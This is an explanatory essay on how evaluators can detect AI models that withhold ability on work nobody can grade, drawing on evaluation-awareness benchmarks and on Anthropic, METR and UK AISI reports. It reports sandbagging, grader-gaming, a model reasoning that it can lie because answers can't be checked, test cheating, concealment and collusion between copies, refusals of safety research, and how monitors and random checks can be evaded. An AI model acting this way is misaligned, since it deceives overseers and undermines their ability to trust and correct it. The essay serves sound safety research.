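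The reply has a limit, which Stastny and Shlegeris of Redwood Research explain with a deliberately simple picture of a withholding model. The model decides globally whether to hold back in general, and locally whether to hold back on this type of input. Training on good examples might change the global decision, which would also improve the model's other work, or it might change only the local one. A model trained on grandmasters' chess moves might acquire a reflex to answer chess questions accurately but keep withholding everywhere else, having learned to treat whatever appears in training as an exception.

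Stastny and Shlegeris don't think this is easy for a model. It has no obvious way to memorise which inputs the developers train on, and it would have to sort them consistently, perhaps without writing down any reasoning. They leave open whether training usually changes the global decision or only the local one. This matters to an evaluator because, if only the local decision changes, training on proxies makes the proxy scores accurate but doesn't improve the reviews.

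Another reply is that the model may misjudge what people can check. The text of a proposal doesn't reveal whether a colleague has already run the experiment, or whether a better model will go over the reviews next year. Mistakes in either direction help the evaluator, because the model may hold back and get caught if it wrongly believes that nobody can check a task, and it does honest work if it wrongly believes that somebody can.

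Models make mistakes about how people assess them. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) quotes METR's observation that GPT-5 sometimes recognised a test but credited it to the wrong organisation, such as Redwood Research. In an example from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, a user asked an early version of the model to schedule a lesson for a date that had already passed. The model guessed that the grader's clock might be set differently, and didn't ask the user what they meant.

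A model does not need to classify every task correctly, though. It could do honest work whenever it is unsure and hold back only where it is confident that no check is possible. More capable models will probably also misclassify fewer tasks.

### How well models recognise a test

Most research on this subject measures *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is taking a test. The usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen test a higher "this is a test" score than a randomly chosen example of ordinary use. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect recognition gives 1.

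Needham and colleagues built the first dedicated benchmark in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They gave nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of a model working as an agent.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, repeated the exercise with 12 newer models and 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from ordinary use. They noticed that a question that reveals one model's awareness may barely work on another, so they chose up to five questions for each model from a list of 20. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model tested scored highest in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families. Claude Opus 4.6 had the top score overall, and since it already has successors, current models may score higher.

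Li and colleagues treat these figures as an upper bound on what models notice unprompted, because a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so by itself. This assumes that models answer honestly. A model could also withhold ability on this test to hide its awareness, and nobody has yet checked for that.

The models may also have been partly recognising each other's style. In a separate experiment, every model rated conversations written by Claude models as more like ordinary use than those written by GPT or Gemini models. The choice of writing model explained 11.25 percent of the variation in scores, when ideally it would explain none.

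*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple classifiers trained on the internal activity of six models could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones, with an AUROC above 0.7 for every model. It also describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model. The model had mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

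Such remarks are becoming more common in some models. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 wrote about being evaluated significantly more often than earlier models had. But a model may also recognise a test and never mention it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model built to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it believes it is being evaluated, but never say so in words. Someone reading the text for hints of awareness would not know what the sign means, but researchers can use it to check whether their detection methods are correct.

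### Knowing what can be graded

Knowing that a task is a test is different from knowing whether anyone can grade it. The reviewing model might realise both that a proposal comes from an evaluator and that the evaluator has no answer key. Or it might believe it is working for a real client and expect the client to check its arithmetic. To withhold selectively, a model needs to know only which tasks can be graded. That may be much easier to work out than whether a task is a test, because a statistics problem, unlike a funding recommendation, usually looks like it has a right answer.

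The benchmarks measure this only indirectly. One of the 20 questions in EvalDetectBench is whether the requester already seems to know what a good response would look like. Li and colleagues use it as a clue that a transcript comes from a test, but it is close to the question of whether somebody can grade the answer.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, distinguishes two kinds of awareness in *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)*. Grader awareness means reasoning about the purpose of a task and which behaviours it rewards. Alignment-evaluation awareness is the narrower recognition that a task tests honesty or ethics. GPT-5 showed grader awareness in 48 percent of samples and alignment-evaluation awareness in 14 percent. A sample counted if it contained even one sentence of such reasoning, and the rates varied greatly between tasks.

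The two kinds of awareness can also develop separately. OpenAI looked back at the reinforcement learning that made its model o3 more capable, before any safety training. Over that period, the share of samples in which the model wrote about alignment testing rose from 2 to 20.6 percent on alignment tests but stayed at zero on tests of hard engineering work. Reasoning about grading, reward and oversight in general became more common on both. Looking only for remarks about alignment tests would have missed the change on the engineering tests.

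Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase. On one task, the share of samples with such reasoning rose steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length. Such reasoning was also hard to spot, because the model began to refer to whoever might be assessing it by words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard", which the researchers found only by reading many transcripts.

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* supports the same distinction. The model seemed to reason mostly about the grader or the reward. The researchers had expected it to work out whether a scenario was real or fake, but that seemed to matter little. The model often correctly identified an alignment test, reasoned at length and then misbehaved anyway.

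Some transcripts show models reasoning about whether their answers can be checked. In one of the tests OpenAI describes, a model answers a survey in private and must then give a copy of its answers to a safety board that can refuse it upgrades. A version of o3 wrote, "This indicates they can't check. So we can lie", and then raised the possibility that a hidden evaluation might compare the two sets of answers.

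A version of Claude Opus 4.8 without the usual safety training produced a milder example in a biological risk test that required it to balance two aims. It reasoned that a grader would certainly penalise one kind of error but probably couldn't verify the other, so it favoured the aim that was easier to check. Anthropic classed this as an ordinary weighing of trade-offs, not as withholding. Still, a model that reasoned this way across tasks would produce strong statistics but weak reviews.

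Models can think about being graded without writing it down. Anthropic sampled tens of thousands of episodes from Opus 4.8's reinforcement learning and translated the model's internal activity at 50 random points in each into short descriptions. In about 5 percent of episodes, the descriptions suggested that the model was thinking about a grader even though neither the prompt nor its output mentioned one. Anthropic thinks this could be an underestimate because it sampled only a small part of each episode, but it doesn't yet trust the method to give precise rates.

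### Do models act on what they recognise?

A model may notice a test and still behave as it would have anyway. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) reviews several studies that found noticing had little effect. Sheshadri and colleagues found that only 5 of 25 models showed a compliance gap (a difference between contexts in how readily they obeyed requests) of more than 1 percent. Knecht and colleagues found that models behaved much the same whether or not they wrote about being evaluated.

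Within most individual alignment tasks, there was no significant relationship between whether GPT-5 noticed it was being tested and whether it deceived. Apollo Research first thought that it deceived less when it noticed, but a better analysis showed that this pattern came from differences between tasks. In one task, GPT-5 was more likely to break rules covertly in samples where it had recognised the test, apparently because it thought harder about the ethical conflict in those samples.

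Experiments that change a model's beliefs are more informative than correlations, and these have found larger effects. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy learned that graders reward a certain programming style while the company's leadership prefers the opposite style. The other copy learned the reverse. They then measured

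grader gap = use of the style when graders prefer it − use of the style when graders dislike it

If the first copy used the style in 80 percent of its programs and the second in 30 percent, the gap would be 50 percentage points, and the model would be following the grader's preference over its developer's.

During o3's capability training, the grader gap tended to grow, while the equivalent gaps between other authorities stayed near zero. Late in training, the model's honesty also depended on its beliefs about graders. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed for its task. Whether it kept the promise depended heavily on whether it believed graders reward honesty or finishing the task. These versions of o3 had not had safety training, so the released model may have behaved differently.

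Højmark and colleagues tested the method on a model that Redwood Research had trained to exploit flaws in its grading. The model's gap on one programming style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training.

A model like this would work hard on statistics problems and have little reason to work hard on reviews that no grader can judge. The argument from recognition therefore also applies to models with no hidden goal, so a gap between checked and unchecked work is weaker evidence of a hidden goal.

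In a different intervention, Anthropic weakened the internal signals associated with being tested in an early version of Opus 4.8. The model then deceived more often and left out more important information. Anthropic takes this as tentative evidence that awareness of a test makes the model modestly more honest and thorough. Weakening unrelated signals had a smaller effect in the same direction, and the interventions made the model's writing worse, so general disruption may explain part of the change. If Anthropic's interpretation is right, even a well-behaved model works slightly more carefully on a recognisable proxy task than in its daily reviews.

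Whether a model withholds ability also depends on its incentives. In one version of an OpenAI test, o3 learned that a high score would prevent its deployment, and in another it learned that a low score would. During capability training, the model reasoned more and more about being evaluated, but only in the first version, where it had a reason to do badly. It withheld ability in 1.7 percent of samples at the end of that training and in 10.8 percent by its release.

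On a different test, written reasoning about oversight fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent over the same final stage, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2 to 0.7 percent. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had acquired better motives or had stopped writing such thoughts down.

### When training doesn't look like the real work

In an experiment published in April 2026, Ryd and colleagues measured how much performance training could recover in models that withheld ability. When the training tasks looked like the tasks the model would meet in deployment, training recovered 88 percent of performance in mathematics and 99 percent in science. When the model could tell training tasks from deployment tasks, recovery fell to 36 percent in mathematics and 60 percent in science.

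In Stastny and Shlegeris's terms, the training seems to have acted partly on the global decision and partly on the local one. Some of the improvement carried over to work that looked different, but much of it did not. Someone who measured the model only on tasks that resembled its training would have seen nearly full performance.

The result is a reason to be cautious about trusting a model's reviews after training it on proxies, since a proposal review looks very different from a statistics problem.

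### Checking after the work is done

An evaluator can stop the model from knowing which items somebody will check by choosing them at random after it has finished. Suppose the model reviews 200 proposals. The evaluator then draws 5 percent of the reviews, or about ten, and pays specialists to spend a week on each. The model has deliberately degraded 20 percent of its reviews, and the specialists notice the damage in half of the degraded reviews they examine. For any one review, the chance that the model degraded it, the evaluator drew it and the specialists noticed is

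0.20 × 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.005

The chance of finding at least one such review among the 200 is therefore

1 − (1 − 0.005)²⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent

An honest model also writes some poor reviews by accident. The table compares the withholding model with an honest one whose reviews are equally bad 5 percent of the time.

| Share of reviews checked | Chance of finding at least one: withholding model | Chance of finding at least one: honest model |
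| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 63% | 22% |
| 15% | 95% | 53% |
| 30% | 99.8% | 78% |

With 5 percent checked, one bad review has a likelihood ratio of about 63 / 22, or 2.9, which would raise a 2 percent suspicion to between 5 and 6 percent. Checking more reviews makes a single bad one less informative, because an honest model will probably have one too. The evaluator should therefore count the bad reviews. In 60 checks, the specialists would find an average of 6 if the model is withholding and 1.5 if it is honest.

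The scheme is weakest against a model that rarely holds back. If the model degrades only the two reviews that matter most, the chance of finding one falls to about 5 percent. The evaluator can respond by checking important proposals more often than minor ones, if people can tell which are important.

Random checks may also deter a model from withholding, since any review could be selected. The version of o3 that raised concerns about a hidden evaluation reasoned this way. But the deterrent works only while the model believes it might be checked. OpenAI points out that a model might misbehave in deployment whenever it believes, even wrongly, that nobody is monitoring it, for instance because the work involves data that the user doesn't want stored.

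The weakest assumption in the example is that specialists have a 50 percent chance of noticing the damage. A model that could predict what its reviewers tend to miss might degrade only those parts of its work, such as which objection it puts first. If the specialists always miss the damage, reading more reviews won't help them find it.

### Answers that arrive later

If the model predicts in its review that a lie detector will miss invented citations, the experiment may show a year later whether the prediction was right. The model has no access to the result when it writes the review, and it can't satisfy a grader by repeating what the grader already believes.

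However, the model can still tell that the prediction will be checked, because a forecast of a measurable result can obviously be scored. It might forecast as well as it can but withhold its ability in the rest of the review, for example by not suggesting a better design it has thought of.

The evaluator can make it harder for the model to tell which reviews will be checked by funding a few proposals at random, whatever the reviews recommend. The model then can't work out from its own recommendation whether the study will take place. Random funding also corrects the bias from running only the studies that reviewers liked. It is costly, because some of the money will go to proposals that everyone expected to fail.

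A delay also weakens the check. Until the results arrive, the developers can't use them to reward or correct the model, and by then they may have replaced it. A model that cares only about its reward for the present task would have no reason to worry about delayed results. The evaluator could still learn something from them about the old model, and perhaps about successors trained in a similar way.

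### Proxies that look like the real task

The experiment by Ryd and colleagues suggests another remedy, making the checked tasks look like the unchecked ones. This is proving difficult even for tests built from real work. Anthropic simulated programming sessions based on its employees' real ones and measured the model's internal signals of test awareness in both. The simulations set off these signals less than invented scenarios did, but only about 30 percent of them produced a signal no stronger than the median for real sessions. If the model had responded to both in the same way, the figure would have been about 50 percent.

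Williams and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) proposed taking a real conversation, removing the last answer and having the model under test write a new one. Li and colleagues found that the original model's style remains after this kind of replacement. Even when they replaced up to nine messages at the end of each conversation, the choice of original model explained 8.4 to 11.3 percent of the variation in how test-like the conversation seemed. They recommend using conversations from the same model family as the model under test.

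Making tasks realistic also solves only part of the problem. A statistics question from a real client wouldn't look like a test, but the model could still tell that it has an answer somebody could check.

A better proxy would be a task that looks uncheckable but for which the evaluator secretly has an answer. For example, the evaluator could ask the model to review a proposal for a study that has been finished but not published. The proposal would look like any other to the model. If the study had failed because of a problem with its detector, the evaluator could see whether the review raised that problem. The evaluator could also compare these reviews with reviews of proposals whose results became public after the model's training, which the model might guess were checkable. If the model did markedly better on those, the difference would be informative about whether it was withholding ability.

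Few such proposals exist, and the evaluator would have to keep using new ones, since a model trained on old cases might learn to recognise them. But this method directly addresses the comparison's weak point, because it measures performance on work that the model believes nobody can grade.

### Work that nobody can ever check

Suppose a laboratory asks the model whether to spend the next ten years on lie detectors or on a different approach to alignment. The laboratory will follow one plan and never find out how the other would have turned out. Specialists who review the model's advice can't tell a subtly bad recommendation from a good one, so random checks won't expose bad advice. An evaluator also can't build a close copy of the question with a known answer, because that would be a different kind of question.

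A model that recognised such questions could hold back only on them and do its best on everything else. It would pass the random checks, the delayed checks and the disguised proxies, and its good results would make its bad advice more persuasive.

If the model can tell which tasks are checked, the evaluator has to rely on its habits of effort carrying over to work that no one has graded. The 36 and 60 percent that Ryd and colleagues recovered are some evidence that such habits partly carry over to tasks that look different from training. The model may also be unsure which questions are beyond checking, since future researchers with better tools might find flaws in its old advice. A model that takes this possibility seriously has a reason to do honest work now. Nobody can measure how strong that reason is, because doing so would require graded answers to questions that have none.

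## How has the reasoning been applied to released models?

AI companies already use their models for safety research, so they have to decide how far to trust work they can only partly check. Anthropic has set out its reasoning in a series of risk reports, and METR has reviewed several of them. Both organisations argue mostly from how Anthropic trained the model, how earlier models behaved and whether the model has shown signs of harmful goals. They rely little on comparing the model's checkable work with its uncheckable work.

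### Could Claude Opus 4 have faked its limits?

In its *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Anthropic (2025) assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4 would act on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. It judged the risk very low but not negligible, partly because Opus 4 seemed too unreliable to carry out a complicated plan. The model often made clear errors on tasks requiring more than tens of minutes of independent work. This argument would fail if the model were only pretending to be unreliable, so Anthropic gave three reasons to believe the errors were real.

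Anthropic had put great effort into training Opus 4 to perform reliably, and holding back throughout such training would be hard. Faking errors would also have been a poor strategy for most purposes, because the errors greatly limited how widely Anthropic used the model and what it allowed the model to do. Opus 4 also fitted a trend of gradual improvement from one model to the next. If its errors were fake, models must have gone quickly from being truly unreliable to being reliable, skilled at faking errors and inclined to do so.

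The argument from the trend compares a series of models rather than tasks, as Greenblatt suggested. It is good evidence against a sudden change, but weaker evidence against withholding that starts small and grows with ability, since the scores would still rise smoothly.

METR, in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), agreed that the risk was low but raised minor objections to two of these reasons. Anthropic had not described the reliability training in detail, and if it consisted mainly of short tasks, a model could still hold back on long ones. METR also thought a misaligned model might gain from looking weak, either to avoid drawing attention to its abilities or to mislead researchers about the long-term trend while it waited for a more powerful successor or a better opportunity. A model trying to mislead researchers in this way would produce scores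 that fit the trend, which makes the trend less reassuring.

### Many small failures

Anthropic's pilot report and its February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 both list "diffuse sandbagging" on safety research as the first danger. The model would repeatedly do slightly worse than it could on work that might lead people to take power away from it. It might write faulty or slow code, invent data, spend too long on experiments, suggest unpromising ideas or give wrong answers where people tend to trust its judgement.

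A model could easily produce each of these failures. But Anthropic thinks that to cause a catastrophe, the model would have to fail very often without its failures looking much more frequent or serious than people would expect from its work in other fields.

Anthropic rated how much each of several factors reduces this danger. The table compares the two reports.

| Factor | Claude Opus 4 (2025) | Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) |
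| --- | --- | --- |
| The model probably has no wish to hold back | Strong | Strong |
| People take part in all critical research | Moderate | Weak |
| Monitoring might catch the model | Weak | Weak |
| The model is only moderately good at holding back unnoticed | Weak | Not listed |
| Training on checkable tasks discourages holding back | Not listed | Weak |

The 2025 report also had one weak factor that Anthropic redacted, so the public lists may differ more than the full ones.

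The only strong factor concerns the model's goals. Anthropic examined Opus 4.6 using simulated scenarios, studies of its internal activity, outside testing and monitoring of early use, and found no evidence that it consistently pursued dangerous goals. This evidence helps assess whether the model has goals that would lead it to hold back, but doesn't show how good its research could be.

Human involvement became a weaker safeguard between the two reports. In 2025, Anthropic thought that selective withholding would be unlikely to more than triple the time needed for an experiment or safeguard. In 2026, it raised that estimate to quadruple and expected to depend on AI more in future. METR pointed out that measuring delay misses another way to do harm. A model can influence which direction a team takes, for example by reviewing research proposals, and every experiment in a badly chosen project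 may still run on time.

Anthropic thinks a model that regularly held back would probably mention it in its written reasoning often enough for somebody to notice. It makes an exception for cases where the reason to hold back and the way to do it are both obvious, because the model would have nothing to work out and might write nothing suspicious. Proposal reviews probably fall under this exception, since writing a vague review takes little planning.

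Anthropic also tested whether Opus 4 could do machine-learning research badly on purpose without a weaker AI monitor noticing. The model generally either sabotaged the research so obviously that the monitor would catch it often enough, or did adequate research. Anthropic gave the result little weight because it was hard to get the model's best performance on such a test. A model that wanted to seem bad at hiding sabotage could also have failed the test on purpose.

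### From checkable tasks to safety research

Anthropic comes closest to inferring ability from checkable tasks in the factor that appears only in the 2026 list. It trains its models by reinforcement learning on many programming and machine-learning tasks, which makes it harder for them to hold back on these and similar checkable tasks. Anthropic expects some of this effect to carry over to experimental safety research. It reports that scores on its safety-related tests have improved from model to model much as those on its general capability tests have. But it does not train directly for performance on safety tasks, and it rated the factor weak.

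The similar pattern is some evidence against the possibility that a model improves at everything except safety research. But it would not reveal a constant gap, because two sets of scores can rise in parallel with one always below the other. The comparison also includes only safety work that has a score.

Anthropic then considers looking for a shortfall directly, but decides not to rely on it. Because fields of research differ too much in difficulty and in the tools they use, Anthropic is not confident that it could detect withholding "simply by observing differentially bad performance on specific subsets of R&D".

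Anthropic admitted that it did not trust its own expectations of how well an honest model would do in each field, even though it sees far more of its models' work than any outsider can. METR had recommended in 2025 that Anthropic make more predictions about its models' performance in advance. A record of such predictions would show how often honest models miss them, at least on tasks that have scores.

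Anthropic also had some experimental evidence that this kind of withholding is easy to overlook. It had instructed versions of Claude Sonnet 3.5 to show ten unusual behaviours, and an automated auditor found seven of them. According to Anthropic, one of the three it missed was a passive form of research sandbagging that people could mistake for ordinary weakness. One miss on an old model is thin evidence, and Anthropic has since refined its methods, but the missed behaviour was very close to the one that its risk reports describe.

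### Could withholding distort the picture of Opus 4.6?

In a short section on this question in the 2026 report, Anthropic says it trained Opus 4.6 to do well on mathematics and software engineering tasks like those in its capability tests, so the model was unlikely to be able to hold back on them. This applies Carlsmith's hypothesis to a real model. Anthropic found withholding harder to rule out on tests of sabotage ability, for which it had not trained the model. There it relied instead on its view that its training methods were unlikely to produce a model with dangerous goals.

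The answer does not cover the evidence that mattered most, a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. Anthropic relied mainly on this survey because Opus 4.6 did so well on most of its automated tests of AI research that the company could no longer use them to show the model was below its danger threshold. None of the employees believed that better software and tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. They thought it had enough "raw power" for research, but said it lacked taste in finding simple solutions, struggled to adjust to new information and could not manage a week of ordinary, ambiguous work.

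Employees described a model with strong technical skills and weak judgement, a combination that could lead an evaluator to suspect the model of withholding ability. Anthropic treated the weak judgement as a real limitation, which is the more likely explanation for a model trained mainly on checkable tasks.

METR was not satisfied with the survey either. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* notes that three of the 16 employees had first said such a replacement was likely, and two had said it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them, and METR worried that the follow-up had put pressure on them. It recommended developing harder tests that could show what the model was unable to do. METR made a similar complaint about a survey in Anthropic's wider risk report of February 2026. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*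 concludes that this part of the report does not adequately support its own conclusion.

A test score can understate a model's ability even when the model withholds nothing. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to make a piece of code run faster, for example, the model achieved a 427-fold speedup with new supporting software, more than double its result with the standard setup.

During training, the model's scores also fell modestly on two tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Anthropic could not explain why. A misaligned model might hide such abilities, so the drops were worth examining, though Anthropic does not believe that withholding caused them. Because both tests are scored, researchers can at least try to restore the earlier performance, but Anthropic might not have noticed if the model's research advice had got slightly worse over the same period.

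### When the argument rests on the model's goals

METR reviewed two versions of the Opus 4.6 report, which it received on February 11 and March 3, 2026. It agreed with the overall conclusion that the risk was very low but not negligible. However, it only "mostly" agreed that diffuse sandbagging added little risk, whereas in 2025 it had agreed outright with the same claim about Opus 4.

The reason was that Anthropic's case depended on its assessment of the model's goals, which METR did not think was sensitive enough. METR expected the model to recognise many of the simulated scenarios as artificial. It also knew of misbehaviour that the assessment had not caught. METR found cheating in 19 of Opus 4.6's runs on its own tasks, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although it used different software and checks for the two models. Opus 4.6 also often played down incomplete solutions, for example by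 calling a problem "directionally correct", which is similar to how Greenblatt describes current models.

None of this shows that Opus 4.6 held back on safety research. But Anthropic rated the model's lack of harmful goals as the only strong protection against diffuse sandbagging. If the evidence that it lacks such goals is weaker than Anthropic thought, the remaining factors are ones Anthropic itself called weak.

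METR added that it was more confident because the public had already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Public use is a reasonable check for dramatic misbehaviour but a poor one for slightly worse research, which would not cause an incident.

The reviews were also not fully independent. Anthropic had a general right to block publication of the 2026 review, and METR reworded one minor point to protect confidential information. METR says the change did not affect any of its major conclusions.

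### Asking the developer

When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it asked OpenAI to confirm a list of assumptions about the model. METR later gave Anthropic a similar checklist for Opus 4 and included the checklist in its review. METR asked whether Anthropic had trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce a relevant ability. It also asked whether anyone had seen the model, at any point in training, "play dumb" or reason about how to do badly in evaluations, and whether Anthropic's monitoring should have detected such behavior. Finally, it asked whether Anthropic knew of any special reason to think the model's test scores were misleading.

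Answers to these questions can reveal things that comparing scores would not. A developer sees earlier versions of the model and huge numbers of training transcripts, while an outside evaluator may see only the finished model. An earlier version openly discussing how to fail a test would be much stronger evidence of withheld ability than an unexpectedly low score.

The answers can only be as accurate as the developer's knowledge of its own training. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on what Opus 4 wrote in its reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. A model under such pressure can learn to leave incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning. METR also interviewed one employee and found no substantial inconsistencies with the company's answers, but it has not been able to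 publish those answers.

### When a model cheats on the tests

METR's June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol shows how uncertain a measurement can be even when every task has a score. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. For example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

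The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

A model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting the attempt as a failure can therefore make the model look less able than it is, even if it was trying to score as high as it could.

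METR did not consider any of these numbers reliable, so it looked at scores OpenAI had shared on other benchmarks and at the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Based on these, it believed that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models at software and research tasks.

The cross-check in METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol compares performance across tasks, but all the tasks have scores, and METR used it to resolve an uncertain measurement, not to look for withheld ability. The report has no separate argument about deliberately low scores. The cross-check would be weak against them because, as METR said in 2025, a misaligned model might try to mislead researchers about the trend.

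### Why better behaviour might be more worrying

GPT-5.6 Sol also concealed misbehaviour, and in one kind of incident it tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR still found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had noticed these incidents and reported them to METR, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies, such as a systematic attempt to gain power. METR partly credited OpenAI's extensive monitoring and its policy of not training against the model's written reasoning, which gives a model less reason to hide its intentions.

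METR says it could become more concerned if future models show far fewer bad tendencies. Such models might be better behaved, or they might have learned to evade detection. METR thinks the second explanation is plausible because GPT-5.6 Sol was already aware of its situation and reasoned about its tests. It says a traditional evaluation before release cannot determine which explanation is correct, because doing so would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

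How much a cleaner record says about a model's behaviour depends on why the record improved. If a developer repeatedly trains away whatever its monitors catch, a clean record partly shows that the model has learned what the monitors look for. An improvement is better evidence of good behaviour if it occurs without such training, or on checks that the developer never used to guide training. METR had recommended in its review of Opus 4.6 that Anthropic set aside some checks in this way.

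The reassuring half of the argument applies only weakly to withheld ability. A company that is good at catching cheating may still be bad at noticing a model that holds back when reviewing proposals. Cheating leaves evidence, such as stolen source code in a submission, but a mediocre review contains nothing that a monitor could recognise as misconduct.

### Searching old transcripts

The UK AI Security Institute looked for withholding by reviewing records of its own past tests, which covered a wide variety of models and tasks. Bloom and Cooney report in *White Box Control at UK AISI* that their colleagues found no evidence of sandbagging, but did find some cases in which models recognised a test, and some "soft refusals".

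The search was for overt signs, but the institute's other experiments suggest that many signs are not overt. In one, researchers told Llama-3.3-70B to do very badly on hacking exercises, without telling it to be subtle, and its accuracy fell from 46 to 26 percent. An AI monitor then read the transcripts and scored how suspicious each one was. It scored a withholding transcript higher than an honest one only 74 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. That figure is rough because only 17 transcripts counted as withholding. Bloom and Cooney explain that deliberate and honest failures are easier to mistake for each other on harder tasks.

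Classifiers that read the model's internal activity did much better, at 97 to 99 percent. However, the researchers found it hard to decide what score should count as suspicious, and results were worse for some models they had trained, rather than instructed, to withhold ability.

A search that finds nothing is more reassuring if it would usually detect a model that is withholding ability. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 2 percent chance that a model is withholding, and that the search never flags an honest model. Finding nothing lowers that probability to about 1 percent if the search would catch a withholding model half the time, but only to about 1.8 percent if it would catch one a tenth of the time.

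The institute's research-sabotage tests vary the purpose of the research and the model it concerns, so they come closer to comparing performance under different incentives than anything in Anthropic's reports. According to Anthropic, refusals to help with AI safety research were especially common in the institute's tests of Claude models released before Opus 4.6. An open refusal is not withholding, because the user can see that the model has not done the work.

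Anthropic says that Opus 4.6 refuses such tasks much less often. METR objected that this improvement meant little unless its cause was known, but dropped the objection after Anthropic explained the cause privately. The cause mattered because a model that stops refusing might have become willing to help, or it might accept the task and do less than it could.

### Later risk reports

In its April 2026 update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic kept diffuse sandbagging on safety research as the first risk pathway. In August it raised its general estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic was therefore responding to what models had visibly done, not to a gap between their checkable and uncheckable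 work.

*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on the August report, says that part of the report's reasoning treats absence of evidence as evidence of absence. Anthropic considers unknown misalignment unlikely because it thinks models are unlikely to misbehave in secret. The commentary makes an exception for sandbagging, which is inherently hard to detect. Zvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, adds that the trust with the power to request an outside review of the report had not requested one.

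None of these assessments could rule out that a model does its best on scored tasks, never writes about holding back, and gives slightly worse advice than it could on open-ended safety research. OpenAI's paired tests of GPT-6 Astra come closer to a direct check, but only on coding tasks that the company could score.
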